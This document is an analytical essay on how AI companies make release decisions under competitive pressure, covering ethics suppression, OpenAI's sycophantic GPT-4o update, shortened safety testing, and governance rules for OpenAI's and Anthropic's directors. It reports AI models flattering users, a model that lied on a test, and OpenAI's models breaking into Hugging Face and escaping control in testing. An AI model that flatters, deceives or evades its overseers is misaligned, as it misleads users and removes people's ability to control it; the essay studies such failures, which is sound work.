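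*The Slippery Slope* (2014) uses Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, the habit of excusing oneself discussed earlier with Hagendorff's virtues, to explain how small lapses lead to larger ones. In a case of fading, an executive absorbed in the launch date may not have noticed that there is a moral question, and a reminder about the hospital could be enough. A morally disengaged executive has noticed the question but already has an answer, such as "a determined attacker would get in anyway", and so needs a colleague who is willing to argue.

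Companies often respond to such problems with ethics training. Tenbrunsel and Messick expect it to have limited effects because it usually ignores self-deception. People who have stopped seeing a decision as a question of ethics won't think to apply what they learned in an ethics course.

### Safety structures that don't affect the work

The company in the example has a testing team, a safety committee and a written limit, and may still launch with the hospital problem unfixed. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation for such gaps in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because society expects them to, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. When following those structures closely would interfere with daily work, organisations tend to separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.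 They pointed out that a no-smoking sign helps protect a company from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces the rule.

One theory is that organisations depend most on appearances when outsiders can't easily judge what they produce. AI safety work is hard for outsiders to judge. Customers can tell whether a model writes good code, but they can't see the attacks that a safety team prevented.

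OpenAI may be an example. In 2023 it announced a "Superalignment" team to prevent disasters from AI far more advanced than today's, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company never delivered it. The team had a mission, well-known leaders and much publicity, but by that account it lacked the resource it needed most. The promise was still useful because it gave staff and journalists a number to hold the company to.

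### Frimpong's four companies

The business researcher Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, applies these ideas to Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He uses "ethics suppression" to describe cases where a company's formal ethical oversight makes little difference to its decisions. He distinguishes this from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language or committees mainly to look responsible. Under ethics suppression, reviewers and executives may both take the reviews seriously, but the launch still goes ahead on time.

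Frimpong describes five mechanisms, all of which could weaken the hospital objection. The safety team may be able to give advice but not to delay anything (reduced escalation capacity). The schedule may leave it only two days to investigate (temporal compression). Leaders may care more about beating the rival (strategic prioritisation). The security, legal and product teams may each assume that another team is handling the problem (organisational fragmentation). The company may have a prominent responsible-AI office but not invite its staff to the launch meeting (institutional visibility without operational authority). The last mechanism overlaps heavily with reduced escalation capacity, since in both cases the safety team can't stop a launch.

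Frimpong studied the four companies using their published policies, public statements by executives and employees, news investigations and academic work. He coded this material by hand, recording what ethics structures each company had, whether those structures could influence decisions, how much competitive pressure the company faced, whether staff could escalate concerns, and the outcome. He reported a pattern only when several independent sources supported it. He concluded that all four companies had visible ethics structures with limited authority, and that competition shortened the time for review.

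The study is better at describing the problem than at showing how common it is or what causes it. Frimpong chose companies that faced strong competition and had documented disputes about ethics, so it isn't surprising that he found both. He had no company under light pressure to compare them with. Some of his evidence also predates the race he blames. Google dismissed the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru about two years before ChatGPT appeared, and part of the case against Meta concerns the moderation of social media. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft and takes this as a sign that even mature governance is at risk, but it could equally mean that such governance works.

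Frimpong acknowledges that he coded everything alone, interviewed nobody, and can describe observable patterns but not what companies intended. Public documents can show that a company had a safety committee, changed its rules or lost senior staff, but they seldom show what the committee told the executives. If a committee approves 20 launches in a row, it may be powerless, or engineers may be fixing problems in advance because they know it would otherwise refuse. Successful objections may also leave no public record, because they often end with an engineer quietly fixing a bug. Failed objections may come to light when someone resigns or talks to a reporter, though confidentiality agreements hide some of them.

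### An update that "felt" slightly off

OpenAI has published an unusually frank account of an objection it overruled. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

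OpenAI's standard tests of the new version generally looked good, as did its A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the update with those of other users. But some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. Its managers had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that users liked. They released it, and the company now says this was "the wrong call".

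A larger A/B test wouldn't have revealed the problem. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model scores as well with a million users as with a thousand, so a larger test only makes the company more confident. The testers' unease was the best evidence that something was wrong, but they had no number to weigh against the company's metrics.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Staff called the new version of ChatGPT HH, and four employees said its users were more likely to come back every day. The Model Behavior team, which looked after the chatbot's tone, warned that HH went too far in prolonging conversations and validating users. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

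OpenAI gives a milder account, saying nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed sycophancy in one place and recorded something vaguer in another. In that case, as when the hospital became "amber", a specific warning had been reduced to a vague feeling by the time anyone had to decide.

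Users complained about the HH update at once, and by Monday 28 April OpenAI was rolling it back. But the March version it restored, GG, was also too sycophantic, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. The wider problem was that OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

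Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which flattered users less and which outside experts found safer. By October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, had declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That goal gives staff a reason to hope the more agreeable version wins the next A/B test, even though it doesn't require anyone to weaken a safeguard.

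### From six months of testing to days

An objection can also come too late to change much. In spring 2024 OpenAI used its new Preparedness Framework for the first time on a major model, the original GPT-4o. Leaders had set a May launch date, and the company invited employees to a launch party before the tests had begun. Testers fitted the evaluations for catastrophic risks into a single week. "We basically failed at the process," one person told The Washington Post, in a report carried by the Sun Journal.

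OpenAI's spokesperson said the launch had been stressful but the company "didn't cut corners". A member of the preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". The same person said the team had done dry runs for weeks and had human evaluators waiting in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Company leaders had also agreed in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

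A year later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its testing time. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that the complaints came from eight OpenAI staff and outside testers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

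OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation does help, since a computer can now run in an afternoon tests that once took a team several weeks, but it mostly speeds up tests that somebody has already designed. One person familiar with the testing of GPT-4 said that dangerous abilities were discovered only two months in, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. If testers need that long to work out what to look for, running existing tests faster won't help much.

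The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI sometimes tested "checkpoints", unfinished versions of a model that engineers then kept changing. OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the models it released. Two weeks later it shipped the sycophantic update, in which several changes that had each seemed harmless produced a bad model when combined. Sycophancy is a different kind of risk from biological weapons, but the episode gives less reason to rely on OpenAI's claim that the tested and released models were nearly identical.

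A short testing period also means that testers need stronger evidence to delay a launch. A company can easily give a tester another week to look into an odd result three months before launch, but three days before, with customers waiting and a launch event scheduled, the same tester needs something close to proof.

### Pressure on the findings themselves

The people who write safety findings know what will happen if they report a danger. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky explains that Anthropic's old policy would have required the company to pause or slow down alone if it declared that a model had crossed either of two high thresholds, one for weapons and one for automated AI research. He thought this could be extremely damaging to the company and bring the public little benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and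 that protections were on track to be strong enough.

He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. His view is some evidence, since he was there and volunteered an embarrassing fact about his own employer. Anthropic had also acted on a lower threshold in May 2025, but it could meet that threshold's requirements, so admitting the danger was much less of a burden than a pause would have been. People who have deceived themselves in the way Tenbrunsel and Messick describe would also sincerely report that their decisions were reasonable.

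A series of reasonable calls can still add up to a biased result. Suppose a test correctly identifies a dangerous model 90% of the time. If the staff run it once, they will wrongly clear such a model 10% of the time. Now suppose that whenever the result is "dangerous" they look for a flaw in the test, find a plausible one and run it again, up to three times in all, but that they accept the first "safe" result without question. If the errors are independent, they will wrongly clear the model

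1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27,

or 27% of the time. There may have been a good reason for every rerun. The bias comes from checking only the unwelcome results. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but Karnofsky's confidence in each call wouldn't rule it out. A company can guard against the problem by deciding how many times it will run a test before it sees any results.

Karnofsky expects that ending the automatic pause will make it easier for the company to be honest in its risk reports, and he may well be right. But the company no longer has to stop when it reports a dangerous ability.

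Staff can also accept a finding and then decide that the relevant rule doesn't apply. Gallagher, who writes for the advocacy group the Midas Project, gives examples. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" rating for cybersecurity. Critics thought the rating required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said those safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. xAI had a rule against deploying models that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week after publishing the rule, it released a model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the rule didn't cover a model designed for coding.

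OpenAI's interpretation is at least arguable, but xAI's is hard to defend, since a coding agent that lies about its work can do a lot of damage. In both cases the tester's number reached the top of the company unchanged, and someone there changed the conclusion drawn from it.

### Objections that changed a release

Some objections do succeed. Anthropic's safety team got Claude 3.7 Sonnet delayed for further tests during a fundraising round. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to treat certain behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, and it later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over a problem of that kind. Even in the rushed spring of 2024, it held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features while safety work continued.

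In each of these cases, the company had an alternative to permanently cancelling the model. Anthropic could run more tests, and OpenAI could ship fewer features or work on a successor. The agreed fallback version of GPT-4o would have given OpenAI another alternative, and OpenAI could easily withdraw the sycophantic update because an older version was ready to replace it. The Claude and GPT-6.1 objections also concerned a specific danger or failure rather than general unease, and people with access to senior leadership backed them. The Claude team could warn Amodei directly, and OpenAI's head of safety systems publicly explained the GPT-6.1 decision.

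Most of these successful objections also cost companies little money, since they led only to a few days of testing or a missing feature. They don't show that a company would accept an objection that cost it billions. GPT-6.1 Astra is the main exception. Companies may also be more willing to describe the objections they accepted than the ones they rejected.

Outsiders sometimes support safety objections. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safety experts argued that the models might have reached a level at which OpenAI's own rules required a pause, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI slowed down the following month. It is unclear whether the experts influenced that decision, but the break-in was public by then, so nobody inside the company could have played it down.

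An objection can also succeed and then lose influence years later. In 2020, some OpenAI employees worried about Replika, an app that used the company's technology to provide chatbot companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the technology with questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. In October 2025, under pressure to attract more users to ChatGPT, the company said it would soon allow erotic conversations for adults. Altman said it could do so because it had mitigated the serious mental health problems. If so, the company had answered the objection, but it left the question of how erotica might affect users' well-being to a newly formed council of experts.

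Karnofsky describes a more durable arrangement at Anthropic. Making a model resist misuse takes work from many departments with different priorities, the fragmentation that Frimpong worries about. Anthropic's policy gave these departments a shared public goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people from many of them to keep the work on track. The company also published a report on how its protections worked. When someone later proposed loosening a filter or exempting a customer, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in the next update to that report. The company could still make the change, but the person who wanted it had to justify it.

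## Company rules that limit which reasons directors may consider

An Anthropic employee who wanted to loosen a filter had to expect to explain the change publicly, but could still have given a purely commercial explanation. A company can go further by limiting the reasons its directors may consider in its corporate charter, as OpenAI did in October 2025. When OpenAI's directors decide questions of safety, they must ignore how the decision would affect stockholders financially, which makes the rule a legal version of Raz's exclusionary reasons.

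### The default in Delaware law

Most large American companies register in Delaware and follow its corporate law, wherever their offices are. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. They can spend money on safety, and courts seldom interfere with decisions made honestly, on good information and without a personal conflict. But directors must be able to connect the spending to the stockholders' interests. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the controlling owners of Craigslist had tried to protect the website's community spirit from eBay, a minority stockholder. The court struck down their main defence because people who run a for-profit company can't openly aim not to increase its value for stockholders.

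Directors of an ordinary company could therefore justify delaying the model with the leaky filter by citing the risk of lawsuits and lost customers. Their justification would be weaker if they admitted that the company would never profit from the delay.

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of the people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company. The PBC statute does not specify how much weight each should get. A court will accept the balance if the directors were informed and had no personal conflict, and if a person of sound judgement could have approved the decision. In the example, launching now and waiting six weeks might both meet this test.

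The people these directors must consider include strangers whom the model might harm. Those strangers could sue over an actual injury, but not over how the directors balanced their interests. Only stockholders can bring that case, and in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A stockholder with $2 million in the company may well be more likely to complain about a delayed release than about a weak filter.

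### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 created a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) outside the nonprofit's control. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees and nonprofit lawyers, objected. OpenAI then agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge, but the campaign pointed out that the PBC's directors would still have no primary duty to the nonprofit's mission unless the certificate of incorporation gave them one.

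The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have challenged the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Both states let the plan go ahead on similar conditions.

OpenAI set out the most important rule of this kind in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). On "safety and security issues", directors of its public benefit corporation (PBC) may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The rule covers the PBC board's decisions on these issues and everything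 that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role. Delaware's conditions include the same rule.

OpenAI wrote the rule into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, because Delaware law lets a certificate change the board's usual powers. The PBC needs written approval from the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, to amend that part of the certificate. The foundation must notify California's attorney general 21 days before it agrees to any change in the mission. The list of changes that require this notice doesn't expressly include changes to the rule about what directors may consider.

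The memorandum also protects the committee, which belongs to the foundation's board:

- A contract between the two bodies must give it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.
- It can require mitigations, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the PBC, but can attend all the PBC board's meetings and see the information its directors regularly receive.

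A committee would need the power to go beyond the thresholds to withhold the model whose filter let through only 9 attacks, one of which produced instructions for making a pathogen. If it could only enforce the limit of 10, it would have to release the model.

California's attorney general, like stockholders, can enforce these terms, by taking a dispute over the memorandum to a San Francisco court. Neither side can end the agreement alone. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the attorneys general could in principle also step in if the committee failed to stop a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

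### The leaky filter under OpenAI's rule

If the company in the example had OpenAI's rule, its directors would have to ignore the revenue, the price of their own shares and the embarrassment of a missed launch date. They could still consider how the model would benefit customers and the patients whose doctors would use it, since both groups are part of humanity.

In the earlier figures, immediate release to everyone brought the public a benefit of 40 and a harm of 70, so the rule forbids it whatever it would earn. It's less clear whether the directors should instead release to ten customers, which left the public 2 units better off and earned 15, or wait six weeks, which left the public 5 units better off and earned 5.

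| Rule for the directors | What they count | What they choose |
|---|---|---|
| A PBC's ordinary duty | Benefit, harm and revenue, in any reasonable balance | Anything a sensible person could approve |
| Mission only, when judging whether an option is safe enough | Benefit and harm, then revenue among the options that pass | Release to ten customers |
| Mission only, for the whole choice | Benefit and harm | Wait six weeks |

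The rule's wording leaves unclear whether directors may consider revenue once an option is safe enough, as under the earlier two-stage rule, or may never consider it, because the timing and breadth of a release are also safety issues.

### Who decides that a question is about safety?

The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security issues". In a report on OpenAI's compliance, Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that the company had never publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. The foundation's board set out the committee's powers in a September 2024 resolution, which wasn't public either.

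The rule obviously covers some questions, such as whether a filter works. It is less clear whether it covers a cheaper training method that might make a model harder to monitor, or a military contract that might put a model to dangerous uses. The campaign regretted in 2025 that the rule didn't explicitly cover lobbying, though a company can greatly affect public safety by arguing for weaker laws. Someone at OpenAI has to classify each of these decisions, possibly before any director sees it. If a manager puts "Q3 launch schedule" on the agenda instead of "misuse filter", the directors may weigh revenue without noticing that they have broken the rule.

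The committee can partly correct this, because the rule covers anything its members decide in that role. If Kolter asks for the filter results before approving the launch schedule, the schedule becomes a safety question. But he has to know there is something to ask about. His right to information covers what the PBC's directors receive, so a problem that staff never report to the board may not reach him.

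Staff also make many safety decisions that no director sees. On 27 June 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and by 7 July OpenAI had patched the server and resumed testing. Not For Private Gain takes this history from OpenAI's disclosures, and says it isn't publicly known whether anyone had told the committee. The rule binds directors, so it did not cover the employees who let the evaluation continue.

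### Could competition return as a mission reason?

An executive who may not mention investors can still say that humanity will be better off if OpenAI leads. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the company agreed to keep using, gives this argument some support. Its principles include technical leadership, on the ground that a company can't guide the development of AGI well if it has fallen behind. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI, in an essay of 30 November 2026, called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and cited gains in science, medicine and cyber defence.

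A company's mission can also be a reason to release a model. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". They compared the task to making roads safe enough for everyone to drive on. On this view, withholding a model has a safety downside, because fewer people learn to use it and to defend themselves against it.

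The rule bars directors from considering stockholders' interest in money, but a director could still cite revenue by saying that it matters only because it pays for safety research. If the rule allows every argument of that kind, it excludes very little, since almost anything that helps the company can be described as helping it serve humanity.

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* offers one good reply. It argues that "building AGI is not its mission", because OpenAI's purpose is to make sure AGI benefits people, whoever builds it. The Charter offers another, because it commits OpenAI to stop competing with a careful project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to help it instead, which would make no sense if leading were the goal. But this promise isn't in the certificate of incorporation, so it doesn't legally bind the PBC, and by September 2026 OpenAI had given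 little indication of how it would carry out the promise.

Directors could test the argument by imagining that the rival's protections are as good as their own. If they would still think it vital to launch first, their concern is probably for the company. They could also quantify the argument. Immediate release is valued at −30 and waiting six weeks at +5, so to prefer immediate release they would have to believe that a six-week lead is worth more than 35 units to humanity. That is nearly as much as the whole public benefit of the model.

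The result also depends on what the mission is. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years and removed the last reference to safety in its 2025 form. This affects the rule less than it might seem, because the memorandum ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring. A mission of benefiting humanity also gives directors plenty of reason to avoid harming it. Still, the word "safely" would have made it harder for a director to argue that speed benefits humanity most.

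### Two boards with mostly the same members

The foundation appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them, but when the restructuring took effect, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. As foundation directors, they owe their loyalty to the mission, while as PBC directors they must balance it against stockholders' interests, except on questions of safety. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, told the newsletter Obsolete that this overlap badly undermines the foundation's power to hire and fire. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the overlap mattered somewhat less, because the attorneys general can enforce the directors' duty to the mission.

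OpenAI agreed that within a year it would appoint a second director who sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. In September 2026 it chose Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and has since tested advanced models for the US government. He also joined the safety committee. That leaves nine of the foundation's 11 directors on both boards, according to the advocacy page *OpenAI Report Card*.

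A rule that limits which reasons directors may consider does not settle disagreements about how large the risks are. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. These views make him an unusual choice for a company that wants easy approvals. Another director could ignore investors just as completely, think the risk is a tenth as large, and vote the other way on every close case.

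The critics also worry about financial pressure on the directors. Other stockholders can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, so directors who delay too many launches could eventually lose their seats. The foundation itself received 26% of the PBC, a stake worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. A delay that took 1% off the company's value would cost the foundation nearly $2 billion on paper, which it could otherwise have spent on curing diseases. The directors may see this as a loss to the mission. But the rule bars them from considering stockholders' financial interests and makes no exception for charitable stockholders, so on a plain reading they must ignore the loss.

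The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The campaign fears that this rewards speed. It could also reward risk. Suppose a cautious strategy would certainly multiply the share price by six, while a reckless one has a 20% chance of multiplying it by 12 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The cautious strategy is much better for ordinary stockholders, since the reckless one multiplies the price by only 3.2 on average. But the warrant pays only if the reckless strategy succeeds. The foundation's ordinary shares favor the cautious strategy, so the strength of its incentive to take risks depends on the size of the warrant, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

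### What the critics found after a year

Not For Private Gain went through the conditions one by one in September 2026. Its main findings on safety decisions were mixed.

| Condition | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face attack and other incidents |
| The committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony in court |
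| The committee has an approval right by contract | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contract |
| The PBC gives the foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No visible staff for overseeing the company |
| Most PBC directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Only Altman is in management, but most have business ties |

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review, and had met no pushback. So the committee does use its power, though outsiders don't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. If the delays were short and cost OpenAI little, the lack of pushback is only weak evidence in the company's favour.

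The evidence on the other side is weaker than the table may suggest. A serious safety failure doesn't prove that any director considered stockholders' money. Staff may have misjudged the danger, as the responders apparently did in June, or they may not have told the directors about it. A company can fail badly without acting for an excluded reason, as Heuer's doctor did by forgetting a test. The campaign also opposed the restructuring from the start, although it worded its claim carefully ("potentially").

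The campaign's complaint about staffing is more convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. If they have no staff of their own, they depend on the PBC's executives to tell them what to worry about. The PBC's first annual report on its mission, due around the end of October, was a chance to address this, and the campaign asked for figures on the committee's staff and funding.

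California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, promised in 2025 that "safety will be prioritized". On 16 November 2026 he sued both the foundation and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and that the company has admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, so he can win by proving what OpenAI did and what danger it caused. He does not need to show which reasons its directors considered, which is the hardest part of enforcing the mission-only rule.

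### OpenAI's position

OpenAI disputes that it puts growth first. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that the company has worked openly to understand and fix it. The OpenAI Foundation said its governance is stronger with people like Christiano, who are prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. Altman said in an interview reported by Mint (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*) that he would be happy to tell investors he was making a decision "extremely against your financial interest right now" for the good of humanity.

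OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the shared directors as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together. This defense has some merit, because a director who knows the business can tell whether a six-week delay is needed, and a board of outsiders could be easy to mislead. But the rule matters only when the mission and commercial success conflict, which is when shared directors have the most trouble separating their two roles.

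### Anthropic chooses the people instead

Anthropic relies on a different safeguard, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which still elects a majority of the board after the company's listing in November 2026. These directors have the usual duties of a PBC's directors even when deciding about safety, so they must consider what a delay would cost investors, which OpenAI's directors must ignore in such decisions.

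The difference may be small in practice. An Anthropic director could legally give the investors' loss very little weight. A stockholder with about 19,000 shares, at the closing price on 30 November, could challenge the balance the director struck, but the court would ask only whether a person of sound judgement could have approved it.

Choosing the right directors has some advantages over limiting the reasons they may consider. Nobody has to decide whether a question is about safety, because the same directors decide about filters, lobbying and military contracts. Trustees can also look for directors who take catastrophic risks seriously, which helps with the disagreement about risk that OpenAI's rule can't address. Christiano has served under both designs, as one of the trust's first trustees and now on OpenAI's committee.

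However, the trustees have to predict how someone will behave when billions of dollars are at stake, and they may find out too late that they were wrong. An Anthropic director who gives in to commercial pressure has broken no rule, so a colleague can object only that the director weighed the considerations badly. At OpenAI, a colleague can object that the rules don't allow the commercial argument, which is easier to say in a meeting and doesn't require winning a debate about how much each consideration should count.

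Anthropic requires approval from its board and the trust when a risk report relies on marginal risk. This rule allows the argument about rivals but ensures that people with no financial stake in the company hear it.

### Making the rule easier to check

When OpenAI's directors decide safety questions, they have to ignore sales figures they have already seen, and nobody can check whether they do. A court can avoid this problem with an improper confession by keeping it from the jury. Kolter probably sees the revenue forecasts too, because he has the right to see what the PBC's directors see, but he needs that access to notice when someone has mislabelled a safety question. One solution would be for the committee to reach a provisional decision on the test results before anyone discusses the launch's commercial value.

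**Written reasons.** Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require records, made at the time, showing that the committee considered only the mission. Even if directors write down acceptable reasons for a decision they made on other grounds, an outsider can use the record to check whether the stated case holds up without the revenue, which is the question that matters on Adams's account of exclusion. The record would be most useful if it also included who classified the question, what the dissenters thought and how much the directors relied on the argument about rivals. What the public knows about the committee's two formal delays came from testimony in a lawsuit, and a company may not be sued often enough for lawsuits to keep its directors honest.

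Directors with a personal interest in a launch can recuse themselves and let the others decide. At OpenAI, this could apply to six of the PBC's nine directors. One is Altman, who runs the company. Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi run businesses that are OpenAI customers or could benefit from its growth, according to watchdog groups whose findings Obsolete reported. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined the board in July 2026, run companies that are significant customers. These ties may be too slight to affect anyone's judgement in most cases, and a bank that buys ChatGPT for its staff gains little from a launch six weeks earlier. But if the company thinks the ties matter, it would be simpler to give safety decisions to directors without them than to have most of the board recuse itself each time.

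Under Delaware's public benefit corporation law, owning the company's stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing the public benefit against stockholders' interests. A company that wants its stockholding directors to recuse themselves from these decisions therefore has to write a stricter rule.

A director who owns $5 million in shares loses $500,000 if delaying a release cuts the share price by 10%. The company could pay the people who judge safety a fixed salary and forbid them to hold its shares. It could also stop giving product managers bonuses for launching on time, since they supply many of the estimates that directors rely on. Paying people in shares they can't sell for several years is a weaker remedy, because it gives them a financial reason to prevent accidents that would hurt the company later, but not harm that falls only on people outside it.

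None of these measures shows what a director was thinking, but recusal and pay rules are easy to verify. An outsider can confirm from a contract that a committee member holds no shares, and from the minutes that a conflicted director left before the vote. Christiano asks the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". For the leaky filter, that would mean publishing the limit of 10, the result of 13, the committee's decision and the names of those who took part in it.

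## Outside checks on release decisions

A company that publishes its safety limit, its test results and its decision lets outsiders check its reasoning. Few companies publish all three by choice, and one that does can still launch the model. Some laws now require companies to state their reasons for a release, and outside evaluators have begun to test whether those reasons are true. A court or regulator could override a company's reasons. A rule or agreement that slowed every company at once would weaken the competitive pressure to launch before they decide whether to release a model.

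### Laws that make companies give reasons

The European Union's AI Act puts binding duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. For each such model, a company that signs must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it finds the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margin is left, which foreseeable conditions would undermine its reasoning, and how it decided to go ahead.

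The company with the leaky filter would therefore have to explain in writing why it accepted 13 successful attacks when its limit was 10. Pointing to a rival's launch next month would not explain why the risk was acceptable. The AI Office sees the full report, but the public may get only a summary. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the AI Act, and to make them restrict or withdraw a model.

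California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. The fine for a violation is up to $1 million, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

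New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The bill the legislature first passed would also have banned any release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law much closer to California's, which has no such ban.

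A company can meet duties like these without revealing how it really decides. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that a company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". He finds the published risk reports very useful, but doubts that anyone could write reporting requirements that a determined company couldn't game.

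Some reasons for releasing an AI system are hard to write down for a regulator. Immanuel Kant thought that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it could succeed only in secret. A company can hardly report that it launched a system because changing the date was inconvenient, so an executive with no better reason has to find one or delay the launch.

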